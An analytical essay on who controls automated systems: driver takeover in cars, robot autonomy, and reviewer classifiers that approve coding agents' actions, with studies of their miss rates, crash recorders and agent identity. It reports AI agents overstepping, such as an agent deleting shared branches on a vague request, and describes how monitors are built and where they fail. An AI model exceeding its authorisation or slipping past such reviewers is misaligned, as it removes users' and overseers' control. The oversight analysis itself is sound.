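In the experiments Liang and colleagues compared, the recommended limits left an average buffer of 6 seconds after a takeover of 2.65 seconds. The car would ask the driver to take over sooner if the driver was holding a phone or traffic was heavy. This depends on a good prediction, and the car can only ask earlier about problems it can detect earlier. Liang and colleagues propose experiments to test the idea but have not yet shown that it prevents crashes.

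Monitoring the driver could help predict whether they can take control back in time. The rescue robot that tracked its operator's head had about half as many conflicts for control as EMICS, but it also estimated where the operator wanted to go, so head tracking may not explain the whole difference. In cars, poor light or an obstructed view can prevent the camera from tracking the driver. Regulators are nevertheless relying more on driver monitoring. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide by a company that sells vehicle security software, says that systems that need a person as a backup must check that the person is ready before handing over control, partly to prevent mode confusion.

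Mode confusion also has simpler remedies. When a driver switches off a system covered by Regulation 157, the car must not automatically switch to a lesser mode that still steers or controls the speed, so the driver only has to remember that the system is off. After a second fatal crash, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and act only once each time they show too steep an angle, so that pilots don't have to counter it repeatedly.

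Gradual transfer is harder to assess. Regulation 157 allows the car to keep correcting the steering after the driver takes over, while gradually reducing its help. This could prevent a sudden swerve while the driver is still getting used to the wheel. Takeover time cannot measure this benefit because it ends at the driver's first input, before the help begins. The driver and the car also steer together for those few seconds, so the driver may not know whether the car caused a movement of the wheel.

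## Who decides when an AI software agent may act

A programmer supervising a coding agent can usually think for longer than the few seconds a driver has to take back the wheel, because the agent pauses until the programmer responds. But the agent may request permission very often. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Most people answer nearly all of these prompts with the same click, and several companies now let a second AI model answer them instead.

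### The controls a user meets

These agents are language models that can use tools. Claude Code, which Anthropic makes for programmers, can read and edit files, run commands and send finished code to a shared server. Other agents operate a web browser or the user's email account. Users can keep control of these actions, lend it or take it back in several ways:

| Control | What happens | Who makes the change |
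|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | The agent proposes an action and waits for a yes or no | The user, for that action only |
| Standing permission | A rule lets the agent perform one kind of action without asking | The user or an employer's administrator, in advance |
| Interruption | The user stops the agent partway through its work | The user |
| Takeover | The user operates the browser or does a step, then hands the work back | The user, sometimes at the agent's request |
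| Request for clarification | The agent stops and puts a question to the user | The agent |

Approval prompts, standing permissions and interruptions are all forms of adjustable autonomy. A standing permission works like the drone's height limit. Requests for clarification give the agent some switching authority too, since it can return a decision to the user at any time, but it can't take one that the user has kept. By Jiang and Arkin's definition, this arrangement is not mixed initiative.

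Some products give the agent more control. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which can use a browser, may ask the user for feedback and in some cases continue without it, according to *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index catalogue. This resembles the Electric Elves' H(*T*)A strategy, in which the agent decides if the person has not answered in time.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes Claude Code's six permission modes. In Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In the most permissive mode, it runs almost everything without asking, and Anthropic recommends this only on isolated machines. Users can change modes at any time during a session. They can also write rules that block particular tools in every mode, so someone who gives the agent a lot of freedom can still keep it away from a particular database.

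### Taking over a browser

In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems and distinguished interruption, which pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the user also operates the browser or does part of the work. Either can leave an action half finished. If the user might step in while the agent is submitting an order, the designer must decide in advance whether the agent should stop at once, finish the step or try to undo it.

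Browsing agents can also ask the user to take over. Operator, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, does so when a site needs a password or payment details, and takes no screenshots while the user types them. It should also ask for approval before submitting an order or sending an email. ChatGPT agent asks for similar confirmations. It also has a "watch mode", described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, that requires the user to supervise it on certain sites.

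OpenAI's newer cloud browser avoids these handovers. It cannot sign in to sites or complete payments, and the task stops if a site requires either, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. In Bradshaw's terms, OpenAI has removed a capability for which Operator needed the user's help. The user has less to supervise, but the agent can no longer finish a purchase.

Watching an agent has mixed effects on what people notice. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people complete tasks on websites containing dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users into choices they might not otherwise make. Some people worked alone, and others supervised a browsing agent they could override. The supervisors avoided ten of the sixteen dark patterns more often than people working alone, four equally often and two less often. The largest gain was with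 harmful default settings, which 80 per cent of supervisors avoided, compared with 33 per cent of those working alone.

Part of this gain came from caution, since supervisors often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected. Supervisors were also slightly less aware of the manipulation. When Tang and colleagues asked whether they had noticed a dark pattern, supervisors answered no 66 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for people working alone. Several supervisors had looked only at the product the agent picked, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones."

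Tang and colleagues conclude that neither the agent nor the user should have to start every handover. They want agents to flag uncertainty or possible manipulation, and users to be able to take back control at any time. Their experiment supports their diagnosis of the problem, but it tested only existing forms of supervision, not the arrangement they propose.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe an agent's autonomy by the role it leaves to the user. They illustrate all five roles with the same request, for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy:

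| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports on request | Plan and direct all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the tasks | Edit the plan and the results, or take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the research, asking for advice on the way | Comment, pause the work and request changes |
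| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it is blocked or needs consent for an important step | Supply passwords, and approve or refuse |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report alone | Read the activity log or switch the agent off |

The model and its tools are the same at every level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues therefore argue that autonomy is a decision for the developer and does not follow from ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a program that can only do arithmetic has a lot if it runs all day unattended.

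Like the older scales, this one does not specify who may change the level. Suppose three programmers are all approvers, with agents at level 4. The first chose this role from a menu and can switch to another, such as collaborator, at any time, which is adjustable autonomy. The second programmer's agent began by consulting her and moved itself up a level when she stopped replying, which is adaptive autonomy, and she cannot change the level herself. The third programmer's employer fixed the setting, so neither he nor the agent can change it.

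The scale also ties how much of a job an agent does to whether its user can take over, though a designer could separate the two. Users can take over at level 2, but Feng and colleagues say that there may be no way to do so at level 3. An agent could plan and carry out a whole job and still let its user take over. One product can also span several levels. The AI Agent Index finds features of levels 2, 3 and 4 in ChatGPT agent.

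Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent can operate. To find an agent's level, evaluators would first have it attempt a set of tasks alone, then add more and more user help until it succeeded often enough. A buyer could learn from a certificate, for example, that an agent will never go beyond level 3, but would still have to ask who can move it between levels 1 and 3.

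### What users of Claude Code do

People change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people used Claude Code when it still asked before each action by default. Anthropic counted how many sessions ran with full auto-approval, where Claude worked without the user approving anything by hand, and how often users interrupted Claude per turn. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

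| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that users supervise differently as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

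This is plausible, but the two figures cannot show that experienced users supervise more closely overall. A new user can object by refusing a prompt, which doesn't count as an interruption. With full auto-approval there are no prompts to refuse, so interrupting is the main way to object. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to Anthropic's list of findings, which Kostov reproduces in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. The comparison draws on 500,000 sessions. Clarification requests and interruptions both became more common as tasks became harder, but the requests increased faster.

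Claude and its users stopped work for different reasons. Claude stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of its stops, to ask for missing passwords or access in 12 per cent, and to seek approval for an action in 11 per cent. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions. In another 17 per cent, they interrupted because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

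Anthropic treats Claude's questions as a form of oversight, because Claude limits its own autonomy when it is unsure. But an agent that asked needless questions would also score well by this measure, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. A better test would record how often a question prevented a mistake and how often Claude failed to ask when it should have.

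The study has other limits. It covers one company's agent, used overwhelmingly for writing software, where people can run the code to see if it works. Claude itself classified the sessions, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying data. The users all signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by early 2026 was working with Claude several times a day. Such people may have been more willing to trust it from the start. The default setting also pushed new users towards approving each action, so part of the change may come from people learning they could turn the prompts off.

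A later Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that people typically made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. A user who approves everything automatically can therefore still control the goal, much as the rescue robot's operator chose the destination and left the steering to the software.

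### A second model answers the prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a mode in which a second model, called the classifier, reviews risky actions before they are carried out. The classifier, rather than the user or the working agent, decides whether they go ahead.

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without review, because reading changes nothing and programmers can inspect and reverse the edits. The classifier checks the rest, such as commands and requests to outside services. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, biased towards blocking. If the decision is to block, it reasons through the case more carefully and may allow the action after all.

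The second step reduces false alarms. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick judgement alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, compared with 0.4 per cent for both steps together.

The classifier has to decide whether the user has authorised an action, and a request for a result does not authorise every way of achieving it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code). The agent tried to delete a batch from the shared server, although the user might have meant only the copies on their own computer. The classifier should block this because the request was vague and the user could not easily undo the deletion.

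When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns control to the user by going back to manual approval.

Anthropic made this auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. Users who had fixed a different default kept it, and others who had chosen one might be asked once whether to switch. In October the company announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps on those plans. *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the starting mode for all interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, if the user has a recent version.

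### How much manual review was catching

Anthropic justifies the change by noting that users had been approving 97 per cent of the prompts. This doesn't prove that they were careless, since a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything was harmless. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they look harder at a whole plan than at one command. A plan also gives people more to disagree with, so the two figures don't measure attention alone.

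A controlled study provides more direct evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in a test environment, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered. Testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The published totals give the full breakdown:

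| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command, and either could block it, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers also got worse with repetition, refusing about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change.

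This is strong evidence that people who have clicked through many prompts are poor at spotting a dangerous one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they had no code of their own to lose, so the evidence is weaker for programmers working on their own systems.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety checks had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Anthropic did not assign users to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so the gap across all sessions could be larger or smaller if the checks flagged one mode more often than the other.

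Another test measured resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run it, and none of the 720 attempts against three Claude models in auto mode succeeded. But even without auto mode or any other added safeguard, only 0.09 per cent of attempts against Anthropic's latest models succeeded, so the test is better evidence of the models' resistance than of the classifier's effect.

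In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an independent developer who has long warned about the security of such agents, accepts the main argument that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not produce safe behaviour. But he notes that the classifier still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He would rather run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm.

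### OpenAI's and Cursor's reviewers

OpenAI built a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain that Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read and edit certain files but cannot use the network. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, it asks for permission. If Auto-review is on, a separate agent answers instead of the user.

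OpenAI illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside the company. Codex ran 9,280 of them in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of 3. OpenAI puts the reduction in interruptions across its sessions at about 200-fold.

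Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't persuade it to approve an action. OpenAI's reviewer also receives the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. Both reviewers make mistakes. OpenAI's refused 90.3 per cent of invented cases in which the agent went beyond its task, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security.

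Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has also made automatic review the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that the reviewer blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it checks, and that the user is interrupted in about 7 per cent of chats. They call the result a dial rather than a switch, because the agent moves freely when the stakes are low and slows down as they rise.

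### Better oversight or less control

Supporters of automatic review compare it with what users were already doing. By June 2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code's users had at some point bypassed permissions altogether or told Claude not to ask again about commands. Trębacz and colleagues saw the same pattern at OpenAI, where frustrated users gave Codex full access or wrote very broad standing permissions. Without an automatic reviewer, these users would often have had no review.

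The reviewer also frees people to focus on decisions they are more likely to examine, such as whether a plan makes sense. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* argues that people can oversee an agent effectively without approving every action, as long as they are in a position to intervene when it matters. Users of auto mode can still interrupt, change mode or forbid particular actions.

Critics can reply that the change moves control even where it improves safety. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", and the sandbox and its limits do stay the same. But switching authority, here the authority to let the agent past those limits, passes from the user to a program. The user chooses the mode, as under adjustable autonomy. Within that mode, software decides action by action whether the agent continues or must stop, which is adaptive autonomy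 inside limits that the user can change.

Codex users cannot always override the reviewer. If it refuses an action, the user can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer then takes the user's approval into account, but can refuse again if the policy doesn't allow users to approve that kind of action. Claude Code's classifier is likewise designed never to approve certain actions, including sending private code to outsiders, but the user can still switch out of auto mode or run the command by hand.

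The classifier must also infer what the user wants. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. A user reading an approval prompt may overlook the danger, but knows what they have consented to. In a set of 52 real actions that went too far, the March version of the classifier let through 17 per cent, or about nine. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

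Users also learn what the agent is doing from permission prompts. After an hour without one, a programmer may know as little about the state of the work as a driver who has been reading knows about the road. If Claude Code then returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, the programmer has to judge a risky action without having followed the steps that led to it. The published comparisons count dangerous actions but do not measure how well users understood what their agents had done, so the size of this problem is unknown.

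The company that makes the agent also influences who controls it. In August Anthropic changed the default for how much Claude Code may do alone on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The change affected users who had not chosen a setting themselves. They could reverse it, but people often keep defaults, as the workers in the gearbox experiment did with the robot's speed. Anthropic also benefits from the change, since it reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25 per cent more pieces of work. This benefit is not a reason to reject its safety figures, but nearly all of them come from Anthropic or firms it hired.

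The evidence is good enough to justify preferring the reviewer to a user who clicks through prompts. Nobody has published a comparison of the reviewer with a careful person who sees only a few important decisions. That comparison would be worth making, because users rejected plans 13 times as often as single commands.

### What older research can supply

These problems are familiar to researchers who worked on earlier software agents. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) argue that language model researchers have neglected what researchers on earlier agents already knew. Their paper is part of a report by the AAMAS community, named after the main conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems.

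The main example is a personal assistant with access to its user's calendar and email. It may move a routine appointment without asking, but perhaps should not cancel an important meeting. It has to ask often enough to avoid doing things the user would have refused, but not so often that it is of little use. In 2000, a software agent called Friday faced the same choice and cancelled a meeting with the division director.

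Mirsky and colleagues object that people usually tell an agent what result they want without saying which decisions they want to make themselves. Besides acting or asking, the agent could then wait, interrupt, refuse or transfer control. It must also allow for slow replies and for actions that have already begun.

Mirsky and colleagues want designers to adopt several existing methods. One is a transfer-of-control strategy like the one Friday followed. Related methods estimate whether missing information is worth an interruption. Mirsky and colleagues would also let users limit an agent's resources, tools and tasks without specifying each action, as planners for uncrewed aircraft already do. They want the software that coordinates several agents to track which agent has committed to which task, so that when one fails, the others can change their plans instead of calling the model again.

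The old methods need additions to work with current agents. Friday had only a few possible actions, and its designers could list what might follow from each, but a coding agent may write a command that nobody has run before. Mirsky and colleagues say the models must therefore account for uncertain tool results, whether an action can be undone, and what the agent has permission to do. Formal guarantees may also fail if the agent misunderstands an instruction. Scerri and colleagues' proof about prohibitions applied only to states and actions that Friday already recognised, whereas an instruction to a language model such as "don't touch anything important" doesn't specify which states or actions it covers.

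The models must also consider whether a suitable person is available. Mirsky and colleagues point out that passing a decision to someone is useless if they lack the time, context or expertise to make it. Claude Code's limit of three consecutive blocks doesn't account for how soon the user will reply or how much they know about the work. If the agent is running without an interface for asking the user, Claude Code ends the process at the limit. This is safer than acting without approval, but it leaves the job unfinished until somebody notices.

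## Finding out who held control, and explaining the action

A programmer finds that a file has disappeared from her project. She may have deleted it herself that morning, her coding agent may have deleted it under a standing permission, or the agent may have proposed the deletion and she may have clicked "yes" without reading the prompt. The explanation and its source differ in each case. If she deleted the file herself, only she can explain why. If the agent deleted it under a standing permission, somebody has to look at the agent's instructions and at what it had read. If she approved a proposal, both the agent's proposal and her consent need explaining.

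The same is true of a robot. If an operator steers it left with a joypad, the navigation software may be able to describe accurately how it picks routes, but that description does not explain the turn, because the software was not picking the route at the time.

Designers can miss this because they usually build explanation systems around the agent's decisions. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), for example, describes a design for robots that can "explain and justify their decisions to humans", with the nuclear industry as one intended user. When an operator takes control with the joypad, some of the decisions that need explaining are the operator's.

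*Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) describes a theory by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen that supports the argument. In his theory, an explanation answers the question of why one possibility occurred rather than another. When the question is about a choice, this comparison makes sense only for a party that could have chosen otherwise. The operator could have turned right, but the software had no alternatives to compare because nothing it computed was moving the wheels.

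Rosenfeld and Richardson also distinguish a faithful explanation, whose logic matches the way the decision was made, from a justification, which only argues that the decision was correct and need not reflect how anyone reached it. The navigation software could produce a good justification for the operator's turn, such as that there was more room on the left, when the operator had turned to read a sign. A listener could not tell from that justification that the operator, rather than the software, had chosen the turn.

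### A collision with a crate

A control record is a time-stamped log of who had control, who started each transfer and why. The record below is an invented example for a mixed-initiative robot like the one Chiou and colleagues built.

| Time | Who has the steering | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:05 | Operator | Operator sets the store room as the destination and drives towards it by joypad |
| 14:02:31 | Software | Progress falls below the limit; software takes over and sounds an alarm |
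| 14:02:34 | Software | Bumper touches a crate |
| 14:02:36 | Operator | Operator presses the button and takes the steering back |

An investigator should first establish who had control when the robot hit the crate. The software had been choosing the direction and speed for three seconds, and the operator had chosen the destination. A good record therefore shows who controlled each choice.

The investigator then asks who started the transfer. The software did, in response to poor progress. If the operator had pressed the button at 14:02:31, the investigator would have to find out what the operator wanted the software to do.

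The investigator next checks the rule that allowed the transfer. The designers had set a limit for lost progress, and the robot had exceeded it, so the software had the authority to take over. If the robot had been making normal progress, the takeover would have been caused by a fault in the program that switches control, and the investigator would examine that program before the one that plans routes.

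The investigator next needs to find out what information the operator and the software each had. Suppose the operator had seen the crate on the video and was driving slowly to get around it, but the software's map did not include the crate, so the software classified the careful driving as a stall. Suppose also that the operator mistook the alarm for a battery warning and believed for another two seconds that the joypad was working. The investigator cannot establish any of this from the record, and needs the map, the video and the operator's own account.

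It is useful to ask why the robot drove forwards only after establishing who held control. The planner took the shortest route on a map that did not show the crate, and the laser scanner was mounted too high to detect such a low object. This explanation is correct, but an investigator who considered nothing else would recommend a lower scanner. The software would still take the steering from operators who slow down for things it cannot detect, such as a wet floor.

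The answers depend on the arrangement for switching authority:

| | Adaptive autonomy | Adjustable autonomy | Mixed initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could start the transfer at 14:02:31 | Only the software | Only the operator, directly or through a standing rule | Either |
| What to ask about that transfer | Why the trigger went off | Why the operator handed over, or wrote the rule | Depends on who started it |
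| Who could have ended it before the collision | Only the software | The operator | Either |
| How the operator gets the steering back | The software returns it | The operator takes it | Either |

The record fits only mixed initiative, because each side took the steering from the other. If the manual described this robot as adjustable, and the operator had written no standing rule, the software would have exceeded its authority by taking the steering, which would matter more than the crate. If an adjustable system had worked correctly and the operator had not handed over control, the operator would still have been steering at 14:02:34. The explanation would then begin with the operator, who might have misjudged the gap on the video.

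### When people need an explanation

Rosenfeld and Richardson connect the need for an explanation to how much control the agent has, and they class explanations as not helpful, beneficial or critical. They see no need for an explanation when a person operates a robot entirely by remote control, because the robot is then an extension of the person. They also see no need when the robot has full control, particularly if the reason for its decision is obvious. An explanation is often critical when the agent supports a person's task, as in search and rescue, where the person has to decide whether to accept the agent's suggestion.

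This scheme works well while the division of control stays the same, but the crate example shows that it is not enough when control changes. At 14:02:30 the operator is steering by hand and, by this rule, needs no explanation. A second later the operator urgently needs one, more about the takeover than about the route. Operators may also need explanations while they are steering remotely. A robot that prevents movement towards obstacles may block a joypad command, and the operator will want to know why.

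*Who's in charge here?* (Methnani, Chiou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of variable-autonomy robots, notes that poor or badly timed adjustments to a robot's autonomy can lead to errors, conflicts for control and frustration, until people stop using the system. Methnani and colleagues expected transparency and explanation to be crucial in preventing this, but found that researchers on variable autonomy had "mostly overlooked" both or had not considered them explicitly.

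They suggest that designers work out what the team's mission is, who needs the information, what that person needs to know and why, and how to provide it. For the crate, the operator needed a few words at 14:02:31, such as "Slow progress, taking over". The engineer who sets the limit needs the speed readings, and an investigator needs the whole record. In EMICS, an operator could learn from the spoken announcements who was driving but had to guess why.

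The two works differ mainly in what the agent should explain. Rosenfeld and Richardson define explainability as a person's ability to understand the agent's logic, and they cover systems as varied as tutoring programs and negotiation software, many of which never take control of anything. Methnani and colleagues deal only with robots whose level of autonomy changes, so people also need to understand why it changes. Their approach is the better guide for an agent whose authority switches. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), a review of research on self-driving cars, makes a similar point. A partly automated car needs to be transparent when it hands control to the driver, but transparency in a car that never needs a driver may serve trust and comfort more than safety.

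More explanation is not always better, as the extra workload in the Army experiment showed. The operator had three seconds, so a sentence that takes four seconds to hear would have been too long.

An investigator can identify who held control after an event and then ask for reasons, but a supervisor deciding beforehand who should have control may need the agent's reasons first. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025), on robots that take apart electric car batteries, mentions research that treats transparency and explainability as factors in deciding when to cede or reclaim autonomy. In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) designed a firefighting robot that proposes its next stopping point and explains the choice while it navigates by itself, so the crew can learn the reason before the robot arrives.

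Verhagen also distinguishes transparency, which means disclosing information, from explanation, which means clarifying it. A control record mostly provides transparency. It can show that progress fell below the limit at 14:02:31, but somebody still has to explain why careful driving counted as poor progress.

### What cars record

The UN regulation on ordinary crash recorders, as reproduced in the EU legal database EUR-Lex, leaves out information about the driver and the date and time of the crash. These recorders can help engineers understand how a crash happened, but they were not designed to record who held control.

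United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that steer themselves for long stretches, requires a separate recorder so that investigators can determine how the system and the driver interacted. The recorder must log each time the driver activates the system, the system turns off, or the car signals the driver to take over. It also logs emergency manoeuvres, severe failures and collisions.

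Most usefully, the recorder stores causes, such as whether the driver switched the system off or overrode it by steering, braking or accelerating. When the car requests a takeover, the recorder stores whether the reason was a planned event, an unplanned one, a system failure or an unavailable driver. It also records when the car weakened or ignored the driver's input, which the regulation allows if that input would have caused an imminent collision. Without this entry, an investigator might conclude that the driver had not tried to steer.

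The recorder's clock must be accurate to within one second. If an investigator compared the recorder with another device of the same accuracy, the true gap between two events could be anywhere from one to five seconds when the records show three. The recorder must also preserve the order of entries that share a timestamp. It must record which software was running, since an update could change the rule for a takeover.

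When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. A note in the regulation links a capacity of 2,500 entries with six months of use, or about 14 entries a day.

According to Doherty (2021), these recorders were meant, under the UN's framework document, to help establish the cause of a crash and the status of both the automation and the driver. The entries describe the automation well but cover only a few crude driver states, such as being absent or having unfastened the seat belt. If a driver sat upright with a hand on the wheel and wrongly believed that the car was still steering, no entry would record that belief.

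UN guidance for newer automated driving systems calls for more information. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* includes readings of the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors around a collision, which would help investigators work out what the software had detected. Under GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, people could also see on the car's display when the automation went on and off. In *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, Chen and Hynd (2025) advised the British government on what recorders in automated vehicles should store, partly for investigating incidents.

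Germany's Road Traffic Act requires a car with an automated driving function to store its position and the time whenever control passes between the driver and the system. The car must also do this when the system prompts the driver to take over or develops a technical fault. The entries must be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. The Act's list of required data does not include the driver's reason for taking over.

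The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, collects crash reports from companies under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A crash can be reportable if the automation was on, or someone tried and failed to switch it on, at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began. The order covers both systems that need constant supervision and those that do all the driving under some conditions. Companies must report the most serious crashes within five days.

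| Question | UN Regulation 157 recorder | German Road Traffic Act | US reporting order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had control? | Each activation and deactivation | Time and place of each change | Whether automation was on during the last 30 seconds |
| Who started the transfer, and why? | Cause of each takeover request and deactivation | Takeover requests and faults, but no general duty to store causes | Perhaps in the company's written account |
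| What did the driver believe? | Only signs such as absence | Not covered | Perhaps in the company's written account |

A car at 130 kilometres an hour covers more than a kilometre in thirty seconds, so a driver could steer by hand for most of that distance and the crash would still be reportable. This suits the order's purpose of finding possible defects, but the number of reported crashes is not the number that happened while software was in control.

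NHTSA has also found that in earlier reports, companies sometimes labelled a system that needs constant supervision as one that drives by itself, or the reverse. An investigator who relied on the label could be wrong about whether the driver was supposed to be watching the road.

### Autopilot's last second

A federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot shows why investigators need to check who held control during a window before a crash. Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to supervise it. In June 2022 the regulator published an analysis of 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had given up control less than one second before the first impact.

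In such a crash, a record that showed only who had control at the moment of impact would identify the driver. That would be correct but would explain very little, because half a second to avoid a fire engine is far less time than drivers usually need to take over.

The investigator has to examine the seconds before the crash, when Autopilot was steering towards the vehicle and the driver was supposed to be watching. Where video was available, the regulator found that a driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. In 11 crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. The investigator has to look at the software and its sensors to explain why the software kept going, and at the driver's attention and expectations to explain why the driver did not step in.

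The timing does not confirm some critics' suspicion that Autopilot switched itself off so that the crash would count as the driver's. Software may also give up control at the last moment because it has detected a situation it cannot handle, and Tesla's own safety statistics count crashes in which Autopilot was on within five seconds of impact. But the length of that window affects which crashes are counted. If Autopilot had gone off 12 seconds before a crash, Tesla's five-second rule would leave the crash out, while the federal order could include it.

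### Two users of one account

Cars have separate controls for the driver and the software, but a software agent often works through its user's own account, with the same password and permissions. If the programmer's server log records only that her account deleted the file at 12:40, she cannot determine from the log whether she or the agent deleted it.

Computer security specialists had terms for this difference before the current agents existed. A 2020 internet standard for exchanging access tokens, the digital passes that let a program use an account, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. A program that impersonates a user looks identical to that user to the service receiving its request. With delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token can show both the user and the program acting for them.

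In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South, Marro and colleagues proposed extending existing login standards so that an agent would carry credentials identifying itself, its user and the permissions the user had given it. Later that year the OpenID Foundation, which maintains one of those standards, warned in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that services often cannot tell an agent's actions from its user's, and it also recommended explicit delegation. In February 2026 the American standards institute, NIST, was still asking for advice on how to identify agents and tie their actions to a person's authorisation.

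Some companies also dispute whether an agent needs to identify itself. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon complained that the agent presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a user has the user's permissions and does not need to announce itself. That may be a reasonable view of permission, but someone investigating a mistaken order would still need to know whether the customer or the agent placed it.

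Logs on the user's side can be much better. Claude Code can export a record of each decision to allow or refuse a tool, including whether it came from a setting, the user's approval of that one action or a permanent approval. A reader can therefore see what rule allowed the action. GitHub's coding agent is listed as the author of the changes it makes to a project, with the person who assigned the task as co-author.

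A good entry for the missing file would combine both sides:

| Field | Typical account log | Control record |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Programmer | Programmer |
| Who chose the command | Not shown | Coding agent |
| Who allowed it | Not shown | A standing permission that the programmer wrote on Monday |
| What the agent was doing | Not shown | Removing files that it had classed as unused |

Automatic review adds another party that can approve actions. If OpenAI's reviewer lets the coding agent act outside its sandbox, someone reading a log that lists only the user's name could attribute the action to the user, who never approved it individually. If the action caused harm, an investigator would need to know why the agent proposed it, why the reviewer allowed it, and which setting the user had chosen to turn on automatic review.

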